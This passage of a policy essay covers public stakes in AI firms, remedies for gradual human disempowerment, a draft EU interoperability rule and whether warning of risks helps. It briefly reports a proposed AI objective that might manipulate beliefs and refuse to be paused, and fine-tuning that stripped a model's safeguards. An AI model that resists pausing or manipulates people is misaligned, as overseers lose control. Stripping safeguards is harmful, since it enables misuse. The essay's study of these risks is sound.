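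President Trump likes the idea of public ownership too. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). No legal mechanism existed for it, though the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In early July, OpenAI floated a 5 percent stake. Tom's Hardware values the stake at about $42.6 billion, or $125 per American, which would pay each person about $6 a year at Sanders's payout rate. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but none had said it would.

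A government that owns part of an AI company also has a reason to want it to grow fast. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) cites experts who warn that Washington would be both shareholder and regulator. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Decoder adds that a public stake makes a bailout more likely if OpenAI gets into financial trouble. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one with other money.

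Anthropic prefers to increase support as unemployment rises. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises Anthropic's plan as capital accounts and wage insurance now, larger unemployment benefits if unemployment reaches recession levels, and something like a basic income only if unemployment is unprecedented. Congress created one form of capital account, "Trump accounts", in 2025. The government contributes $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money is invested in funds that track the American stock market, which already hold listed AI companies such as Nvidia. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let more people have accounts and let the accounts hold more kinds of assets.

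| Proposal | Who would have to act | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Half the shares of large AI companies | Congress | A bill, introduced in June 2026 and not passed |
| A 5 percent public stake in each leading developer | The developers and probably Congress | Early talks, as of July 2026 |
| Wider capital accounts | Congress | A law and a budget for children's accounts, but only a proposal to widen them |
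| Trials of policies for displaced workers | Anthropic | A $200 million commitment |
| A British "National AI Dividend Fund" | Parliament | An essay by Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament |

Anthropic's $200 million would pay for research trials and evaluations, though Fortune (2026) found few details when the company announced it. A large trial of cash payments, which Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years from 2020. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent more on needs such as food and rent. Jobs were still available during the trial, so it could not test what happens when AI has taken them.

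### Why the proposals stalled

These proposals do well on the first two criteria for a lever. A company's board could sign the windfall clause now, and Congress could vote on Sanders's bill as written. Common explanations for the lack of progress are that the costs come now while the benefit is distant, that companies can relocate, and that the triggers are vague. Each explanation fits some of the proposals better than others.

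Much of the difficulty with these proposals is that they impose costs early. Sanders asks shareholders to give up half their property now, in exchange for public benefits that depend on future profits. The expected donation under the windfall clause was small, but OpenAI's experience suggests that the real cost is more expensive capital, which a company faces years before it owes any donation.

Companies' ability to move abroad is a bigger problem for a robot tax than for a public stake. If only one country taxes factory robots, it may lose the factories. Critics quoted by The Center Square say Sanders's bill would also drive AI companies offshore. The bill would still apply to a company that moved its headquarters but kept its American managers or most of its shareholders, though it could not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

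Vagueness is a good explanation for the failure of robot taxes, but not for that of the other proposals. The windfall clause has exact thresholds, and Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. That rate may still be the wrong trigger, because American unemployment has often passed 5 percent in ordinary recessions and could stay low while AI pushed wages down. Anthropic itself tells governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income as well.

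*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans think AI firms should hand over half their stock, so public opposition does not seem to be the obstacle. The politicians and companies that favour sharing the money disagree about control. Sanders wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions, whereas OpenAI and Trump have mostly talked about a share of the gains. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. Some critics object to any large transfer because they think it would make citizens dependent on the state.

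Alaska shows that a promise made before the money arrives can last. Its voters wrote an oil fund into the state constitution in 1976, a year before the main pipeline opened, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, but the capital remained intact. Alaska had an easier start than Sanders would, though, because the state already owned most of the oil.

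An AI company can commit to sharing its gains by giving away a right that it cannot later cancel by itself. The OpenAI nonprofit's warrant is close to this, except that the nonprofit also controls the company. Another developer's board could issue a similar warrant to an independent body, worth nothing unless the company's value multiplied. It would cost existing shareholders little today, and new investors would know about it before they bought in. One possible recipient is the Windfall Trust, which Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes as designed to hold such assets for all of humanity and pay the poorest first.

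## The remedies proposed for gradual disempowerment

A public fund could keep people comfortable after AI took over their work, but it would not by itself give them influence over the companies or the state that paid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud and Krueger co-wrote, lists ways people might keep that influence, but concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

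### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring AI's share of economic output, how much popular culture AI produces, and whether laws have become too complex for people to follow. A second group of remedies would limit AI's influence through compulsory human oversight, restrictions on AI owning assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and social norms. A third would strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The fourth is "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole economy or state serving people when humans and AI systems run it together.

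The paper mostly leaves open who should do these things. The table gives plausible candidates.

| Remedy | Who could act | What they could decide | Indicator | How to undo it | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure AI's share of decisions | A national statistics office | Add questions to the yearly business survey | Whether ministries use the figures | Drop the questions | Firms count a quick sign-off as a human decision |
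| Find the tipping points | Research question | – | – | – | – |
| Require human oversight | A legislature | List the decisions that need a named person's approval | Planted errors that reviewers catch | Shorten the list | Reviewers approve without looking |
| Stop AI from owning assets | A legislature | Deny AI systems legal personhood | Assets that software controls in practice | Repeal the law | A human owner does whatever the software advises |
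| Tax AI revenue | A legislature | Set a rate and define the revenue | Money raised against wage taxes lost | Cut the rate | Companies move profits abroad |
| Speed up democracy | A parliament | Give a citizens' assembly a binding vote on some AI rules | How often its votes change the rules | Let its mandate expire | The government chooses harmless questions |
| Keep AI understandable | A regulator | Accept no AI-written filing that the company's staff cannot explain | Staff scores when questioned without AI | Withdraw the requirement | Staff learn a plausible but false explanation |
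| Provide AI delegates | A developer or public agency | Offer everyone a delegate bound to serve its user | Audits of whose interests it serves | Close the service | The delegate favours its maker's products |
| Align whole systems | Research question | – | – | – | – |

The oversight rule, the ownership ban, the tax and the survey are actions that somebody with authority could adopt next year. Faster democracy and understandable AI are still goals, because someone would have to choose a specific design before anybody could vote on it. AI delegates are partly a product and partly a research question, since nobody yet has a reliable test of whether an AI system is loyal to its user.

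Finding tipping points and aligning whole systems are purely research questions for now. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a career guide, finds it unclear which interventions are best and recommends research first.

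### Stopgaps and shifted burdens

Kulveit and colleagues expect that limits on AI will "likely serve mostly as stopgaps". A limit makes somebody give up a benefit, and the benefit grows as AI improves. Suppose a law requires a human accountant to check every company's books. The law costs companies little while accountants still catch errors that software misses. Once accountants no longer catch any, the check is only an expense, which rivals in countries without the law avoid.

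Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, more bluntly calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term" in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). Both can be true if the rules give people time to develop something more durable. It is an open question which rules would give the most time, and Douglas thinks the answer depends on finding barriers that are useful, feasible and easy for officials to recognise.

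Douglas suggests several studies. One would look at how the British aristocracy lost power with so little bloodshed, and another at why oil did not turn Norway into a state that neglects its citizens. Others would involve choosing indicators and working out how to act on them without encouraging people to game the numbers. Governments pose a particular difficulty because they might gain from reducing human influence. Douglas admits that the list consists largely of research questions, although much of the eventual work will be in building things and changing policy. Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans but received only seven.

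Easing the problem in one system can also shift the burden to another, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a household might earn €30,000 in wages and get €5,000 in benefits. If AI takes most of its work and the state raises its benefits, the household might then earn €5,000 and get €35,000 in benefits. It is €5,000 better off, but the state now provides 88 percent of its income, up from 14 percent. Its members depend far more on voting and protest to protect that income, and according to the paper, governments will have less reason to respond to either.

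Dependence on the state does not always make people weak. Pensioners in rich countries live largely on public money, yet politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. But these countries still need workers and soldiers, so the example cannot show what would happen in a state that needed neither. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that legislators should pass token taxes before governments lose the incentive to. It weakens its comparison with oil states by wrongly claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty".

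*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes the worry about shifted burdens much further. In its scenario, governments keep rescuing whichever industry is visibly collapsing and neglect the slow loss of human influence. One system cannot repair another, because the system meant to do the repairing is already short-sighted in the same way. Courts still overrule governments, and governments still fine large companies, so the scenario is better read as a reason to use those powers while they exist than as a sign that no remedy can work.

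### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the economic and political part of the argument in 2025 under the name "the intelligence curse", an analogy with the resource curse in oil states. They group their remedies under "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize".

"Avert" means building defences against disasters such as an AI-designed pandemic. Drago and Laine want governments to fund sewage monitoring for new germs and to make DNA suppliers check their customers. They see these defences as a remedy for disempowerment because they fear that a disaster, or the threat of one, would lead governments to put all advanced AI under central control, and that whoever held that control would no longer need anyone else.

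Under "diffuse", they would develop AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and models that small businesses and individuals can adapt to their own knowledge and goals. Under "democratize", they propose campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and AI that shows politicians in detail what voters think. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from sitting on company boards. The checks on DNA customers and the ownership ban are the easiest of these to write into law.

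The plan to diffuse AI depends on people working with AI continuing to outperform AI alone. Drago and Laine expect this to hold for at least a few years, and they think the right products could extend that period. Their example was Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge and was then growing faster than any other AI start-up. Coding tools have since moved towards agents that do much more of the work unsupervised, which weakens the example. Drago and Laine accept that this remedy is temporary, but they object to considering only permanent solutions.

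### Greenblatt's alternatives

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that anyone can extend this period by much. Businesses already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, so a few more idealistic projects would add little, and some would also speed up AI itself. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about an hour and a half on the post and doubts that these threats would disempower everybody, though a small group might well end up with most of the power. The post offers three remedies to people who worry about the problem more than its author does:

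- Mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to let others fine-tune their models, meaning train them further to change how they behave. Many firms could then compete to offer versions that serve their users best.
- An AI representative for each person. It would give advice and act on instructions, for example by investing a person's savings as skilfully as a bank would. It would also warn shareholders who were losing control of their company, or voters who were losing control of their government.
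- Public awareness, which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* may have raised a little in October 2026.

Greenblatt gives lower priority to much of what the others propose. Greenblatt thinks open-source AI would struggle to keep up with the big companies, and that forcing them to release very capable models would be dangerous. Redistribution and defending democracy are good causes, but Greenblatt expects less from extra work on them now. Research on aligning a whole civilisation seems hard, and people's AI representatives could do it later.

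Douglas disagrees with that last point. He also guesses that the full solution will have to wait for advanced AI, but he thinks it cannot hurt to try in advance. Who is right depends partly on whether representatives would arrive before people had lost the power to act on their advice, which Greenblatt says is unclear.

Laine replied under the post that interoperability was a great idea and possibly a new one. But Laine still defended trying to steer technology, and estimated that culture and accident accounted for closer to 50 percent than 5 percent of the race towards autonomous AI agents. Another commenter thought automation was worth so much more than assistance that the industry would have pursued it anyway. A well-designed product could change the industry's direction for years if Laine is right, but would probably just lose customers if the other commenter is.

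Another commenter argued against AI representatives. Until AI is very capable, companies and ministries with full-time experts will use it better than ordinary people do, and by the time skill no longer matters, ordinary people will already have lost. Somebody would have to train billions of loyal representatives and pay to run them. A government could require the representatives to put its laws first, and then rewrite those laws. The representatives also couldn't bargain for workers who have nothing left to offer.

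The last objection is hard to answer if representatives arrive late, but people who get them early still have votes, savings and jobs to bargain with. One reply to the second objection is that the powerful are not a single group. Parties and companies with opposing interests would try to corrupt the system for different ends, and some would defend it. That makes capture less certain, but the system could still serve its users badly if every faction tries to distort it.

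### Kulveit's reply on representatives

Kulveit (2025) answered Greenblatt a few days later in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, although Kulveit's own paper had recommended AI delegates. Kulveit asks whether companies and states would get representatives too. They surely would, and could afford better ones.

As an illustration, Kulveit imagines that individuals hold 60 percent of the world's agency, while companies and states hold 20 percent each. Suppose AI then makes individuals twice as effective, taking them from 60 to 120, and makes companies and states six times as effective, taking each from 20 to 120. Everybody can do more than before, but individuals' share has fallen from 60 percent to a third.

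Money already buys better lawyers, and Kulveit argues that AI would make this kind of inequality worse. Companies today have to rely on human brains, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit the best person a company employs. A cheap personal model would have no such chance against an expensive corporate one. Companies also lose a lot of information as it passes between employees, and AI would fix that. Thousands of corporate AI systems could share a single strategy, while those of private citizens would have different goals and face a collective-action problem.

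Kulveit's group tried to study how much these differences matter by having AI systems of unequal strength bargain with each other, but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of money. Funding a full study is one of the clearest opportunities for a funder in this debate. If weak models usually got a fair deal from strong ones, cheap AI representatives would be much more promising.

Kulveit concludes that representatives help "at the margin" but that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. This remedy relies on the state, which, according to the paper, will have less and less reason to empower them. Greenblatt's remedy and Kulveit's may therefore depend on each other, since voters with good advisers would be better able to hold the state to that commitment.

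Engineers could also try to build a concern for human power into the AI itself. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a goal for AI systems that would increase people's power and share it fairly among them. But its own analysis found that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs and would sometimes refuse to let people pause it, presumably because it could not protect their power while paused.

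### A draft rule for interoperability

Nobody appears to have turned interoperability into a bill. A version for the EU, which the Commission would have to propose and Parliament and the member states would have to pass, might look like this:

1. The rule covers every company that sells access to a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations.
2. Within 30 days of releasing such a model, the company must let independent firms retrain all of its weights for their own purposes.
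3. A licensed custodian holds a copy of the weights and does the retraining, so the developer cannot interfere and the firms cannot take the model away.
4. The developer charges these firms no more than it charges its own product teams.
5. The developer may not restrict what the firms do with their versions. Only the custodian may refuse to run one, and only if it fails a published test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons.
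6. The rule expires after three years unless legislators renew it.

Most of the proposal comes from Greenblatt, including the third parties that hold the weights, the limits on terms of service and the need for a safeguard against misuse. The price rule comes from telecoms, one of the industries the post cites as a precedent. When European regulators made former telephone monopolies rent their lines to competitors, they also had to control the price, because a company required to share its lines can still shut competitors out by charging more than they can pay.

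The rule involves a specific decision, someone with the power to make it, and an expiry date. Developers would also keep most of their income, since the independent firms would pay for every use. One indicator would be how often each customised model acts in the user's interest when that interest conflicts with the developer's. Auditors could measure this by giving the models tasks such as recommending a rival's cheaper product.

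Demand is uncertain, however. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller services that ask, but Signal and Threema declined because they worried about privacy. Most people may also be content with the standard version of a chatbot. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that models are already trained to be helpful and that few people have personal data that would improve the models much.

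The draft runs into a problem at the fifth clause, because retraining can remove a model's safeguards very cheaply. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The custodian would therefore have to test every version. If firms submit 2,000 versions, 1 percent of them are dangerous, and the test catches 95 percent of those, one dangerous version still gets through. That would be a good record for most products, but not for models that could help somebody start a pandemic.

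A nervous regulator would respond by letting the custodian refuse more versions or forbid some kinds of retraining. The custodian would then have much of the control over everyone's AI that the rule was meant to take from developers. Its copy of the weights would also give thieves another target, even though the AI Act requires developers to protect their models from theft.

The next step is to measure how well such a test can work. A developer could lend a custodian an older model, no more capable than ones anybody can already download, so that a mistake would add little danger. Hired attackers would submit disguised harmful versions among the ordinary ones, and the custodian would publish how many it caught. One company's board could approve this without any new law. Legislators could then replace the invented 95 percent with a measured figure.

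Even with a perfect test, the rule would not cover models that companies have not released. Greenblatt wants companies to release models more often, so that the AI available to the public is not far behind what the companies use internally. That conflicts with proposals to slow the race by testing each model for longer.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

In the August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud expected this to be very hard, because measuring whether a group can still advocate for its interests requires defining what the group wants and estimating what would have happened if it had wanted something else.

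In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence by 2030, and threats to American democracy, but none on gradual disempowerment. Its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub covers part of the economic side. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the hub's forecasts of a possible fall in overall employment by 2035 and more pressure on entry-level workers. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

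Figures on AI use are the easiest to collect but may be misleading. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that these figures do not distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all the code may have lost control of the work or may be getting far more done. The post suggests also interviewing the people involved.

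In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, 2026), Moon and Boudreaux count decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. If five officials decide by majority, any three of them can settle the matter, so there are ten coalitions of three, all entirely human. If AI systems replace two of the officials, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If AI systems replace a third official, the two remaining people need at least one AI system's vote to decide anything, while the three AI systems have a majority on their own.

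Such a count can detect a threshold that counting AI users would miss, but it could also miss a great deal if the analyst looks only at the final vote. An AI system that chose which 5 of 100 applications the officials saw would have a lot of power even if humans held all five seats. Moon and Boudreaux recognize this and list control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure, and suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the make-up of these coalitions to the AI risks it measures. They also want organizations to check whether they could still restore human decision-making if they had to.

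That check is important because people often delegate decisions without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 to 1, but counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A single score doesn't show who has influence. A society could score 0.5 because everyone had lost half their influence or because half the people had lost all of it.

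### An index with powers attached

The most detailed new policy proposal deals with culture. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice when they lose their jobs or their votes, but may not notice when AI changes what they want. The proposed Cultural Human Influence Index combines four scores, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

- production, or how much of the most popular culture people make
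- selection, or how many decisions about what to show people are made by humans
- participation, or how much people interact with each other instead of with AI
- diversity, or how varied AI's output is compared with human culture.

With equal weights, scores of 70, 30, 90 and 60 give an index of 62.5. If production rises to 80 and selection falls to 20, the index stays at 62.5, even though algorithms choose more of what people see. To avoid this, Sahoo proposes that a sharp fall in any one score within 12 months should trigger a regulatory review, in which the companies would have to justify themselves. Companies whose AI reaches large audiences would report their figures every quarter. Citizens' assemblies, chosen partly by lot, would set the weights and issue binding instructions to regulators.

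This proposal comes much closer than most to something people can act on, because it ties a duty to a measurement. But Sahoo doesn't specify how far a score must fall before the duty applies, and some of the scores would be very hard to calculate. Recommendation algorithms already choose most of what people see on social media, so the selection score might start too low to fall much further.

The plan would also require official approval before new kinds of cultural AI are released, which would give a public body power over what people may read and watch. Sahoo would have courts check that the assemblies' instructions respect fundamental rights. American courts would probably strike down much of the approval system as a restriction on free speech.

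### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (August 2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual disempowerment scenario as too smooth, because Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse and largely leave out feedback that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Reactions would also differ between countries. The EU's stronger social protections might absorb some of the shock of job losses, while China's government could control both the technology and the public debate about it.

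Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden political break, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it by mobilising opponents. The critique makes a single worldwide slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

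If resistance is likely, unions, parties and protest movements are among the actors who could help prevent disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes instead that work on a slow problem can wait until people understand it better. That is a reasonable argument for delaying expensive remedies, but not for delaying measurement, because a survey that starts in 2030 cannot show how much influence people had in 2026.

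### Who has acted

By early December 2026 no government was known to have adopted any of these measures because of the paper, but several had already adopted versions of them for other reasons. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred the recognition of AI as a legal person, which makes it very hard for an AI system to own anything. None of these laws stops a human director or owner from doing whatever an AI system recommends. The EU goes further with a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, due in December 2027.

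Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop and then find that they have no "viable policy levers" for slowing automation. The existing laws are only slight evidence against that prediction, since they have so far placed almost no burden on anyone. The proposals for interoperability, AI representatives for everyone and binding cultural assemblies do not seem to have the support of anyone who could implement them.

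Hollywood's writers have done more than most legislatures to put remedies for gradual disempowerment into practice. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the studios agreed not to treat AI as a writer or make writers use it. The writers could win those terms because the studios still needed them. If the paper's diagnosis is right, such bargaining power will shrink, so other workers who want similar terms should ask for them soon.

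## Whether naming a risk reduces it

Greenblatt argues for public awareness on the assumption that describing a danger can help reduce it, even if the description names nobody who should act. Many people who study structural risk assume the same. If they are right, the complaint that research naming no actor changes nothing is wrong, and a good diagnosis is useful before anyone has found a way to intervene.

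### Four ways a description could work

Describing a risk can put it on the agenda, the list of problems that officials are seriously considering. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments act when people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called these moments policy windows, and they are usually short. A warning that alarms everyone may achieve little if nobody has drafted a proposal by the time the window closes.

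A description can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose every engineer at a company privately thinks its new model is unsafe, but each keeps quiet for fear of being the only one. When one of them says so in a meeting and the others nod, each learns that the others would back a complaint, even though they learn nothing new about the model.

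Some descriptions make a danger measurable, as the credit gap did for lending booms. Others change what people think is normal. For example, many drivers once thought little of drinking before driving, and campaigns helped make it shameful.

| What the description does | Evidence that it worked | What could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the issue on the agenda | Officials begin hearings or drafts after it appears, and cite it | An accident at about the same time prompts them |
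| Creates common knowledge | People who already agreed in private act together after seeing others agree in public | Private concern grows |
| Makes the danger measurable | A decision depends on the new figure | Officials publish the figure and ignore it |
| Changes what seems normal | People revise their view of what others accept, then behave differently | People give the polite answer in a survey |

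### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Soot from burning cities would block the sun, and places far from any explosion would freeze. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell below −15°C. Even 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the world's arsenal, could cause a freeze if the bombs fell on cities. In February 1984 The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War* urged American policymakers to adopt a nuclear doctrine that acknowledged these effects.

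Sagan, already famous from television, had announced the results in October 1983, about two months before the study appeared in a scientific journal. According to Knoblauch (2014), a historian, Sagan worked with a public relations firm, prepared a college tour, and joined a televised discussion after *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. Tens of millions heard the warning that night. Critics distrusted the campaign. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that people were using the theory to promote causes such as a nuclear freeze and unilateral disarmament.

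The American government did at least study the theory. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2022) include a Pentagon agency's briefing from February 1984 and a 1988 study in which several agencies expected severe disruption of food production. But the studies did not change the policy. An official statement on the climatic effects, also in the collection, said that the basic policy remained sound, and that the United States still needed a strong deterrent and should pursue missile defence.

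President Reagan used the theory in much the same way. Asked about his missile defence programme in an interview on 11 February 1985, he said reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it", and he offered the warning as a reason to build the defence (Reagan Library, 1985). The study was not what turned him against nuclear war. Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Reagan had already declared publicly in April 1982 that nobody could win one.

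Other Americans also found support in the theory for what they already wanted. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* describes hawks who concluded that the country needed newer weapons and missile defences, and doves who drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. NTI (2023) reports that some officials worried that wider understanding of the effects could weaken deterrence by making threats to use nuclear weapons less credible.

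The evidence of influence is better on the Soviet side. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, had led a committee of Soviet scientists that studied nuclear winter. In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what’s rotten in Russia* (2000), Gorbachev says that Russian and American models of nuclear winter were "a great stimulus to us" to act. He said this 13 years after he and Reagan signed the treaty that eliminated about 2,700 missiles, when he was running an environmental organisation and so had a reason to stress an environmental motive. In an interview with Der Spiegel (2015), he explained disarmament mainly by the dead end in relations with the West. He also agreed that the economic burden had played a role and brought up the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

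Historians disagree about how much the theory of nuclear winter mattered. Lawrence Badash, who wrote its fullest history, concluded that it did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, thinks historians have dismissed it too quickly. In Rubinson's account, Soviet dissidents used nuclear winter to attack their own government, which had kept the danger from the public and put the dissident Vladimir Brodsky on trial. Knoblauch accepts Rubinson's more limited conclusion that Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened.

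The terms of the agreements suggest that nuclear winter was a minor cause. If fear of it had driven the talks, the two sides would presumably have sought arsenals too small to cause one. Yet Robock and Toon calculate that a war between Russia and the United States could still cause a nuclear winter after the cuts agreed in New START. The theory had also weakened before the 1987 treaty. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller interviewed by Retro Report, says that global models found an effect on the climate, but nothing like the one Sagan was describing. Describing nuclear winter probably strengthened Gorbachev's existing reasons to disarm and made very little difference in Washington.

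### Talk of an AI race

Describing a risk could also make it worse. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race to develop AI, like an actual race, might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They wanted people to look for other ways of describing AI development that would favour cooperation.

The earlier race game shows how this could happen. The frightened developer values racing alone at 5, both pacing at 6, both racing at 3, and pacing alone at 1. It does better by pacing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above two-thirds. At 80 percent, it expects 5.0 from pacing and 4.6 from racing. If talk of a race lowers its estimate to 50 percent, it expects 3.5 from pacing and 4.0 from racing, so it races. Its rival may reason the same way, in which case both race, as the talk predicted.

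Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of companies using talk of an AI race to get what they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence.

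Lobbyists evidently believe race language works, but companies would have competed for money and researchers whatever anyone called it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy. The Transformer article doesn't independently support their view, because its author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Its most direct evidence of harm is an anecdote from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise warns that race language makes sharing information politically sensitive.

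Experiments have not settled whether naming a risk reduces it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Some read an official's argument that the country must stay ahead of China, which had little effect on their views. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, which cut agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. A similar warning from Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to common humanity, had little effect. But everyone in the survey, including the comparison group, first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not show the effect of race language by itself.

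In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. People took about as many risks at 60 percent as at 90, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

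Fernández Domingos and Han found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that the odds of choosing it were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had done so. These were exploratory results from 338 people playing for small stakes. Everyone played the same race, so the study tested the effect of a player's position, not the effect of the word "race". The results still suggest that convincing a developer it is behind could be more dangerous than telling it there is a race.

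Talk of an AI race does not seem to have convinced American voters that safety must wait. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that Americans' views are broadly in line with the White House's. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

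### What AI risk messages do to opinion

Another possible harm is that talk of future risks distracts people from present ones. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines.

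The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

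This is good evidence that such headlines do not crowd out readers' other worries, at least immediately after one reading. But the complaint is partly about governments. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that officials set up task forces on hypothetical systems while laws on workplace surveillance fall behind. A survey of the public cannot test that claim, which would require comparing how regulators allocated staff time before and after existential risk became prominent.

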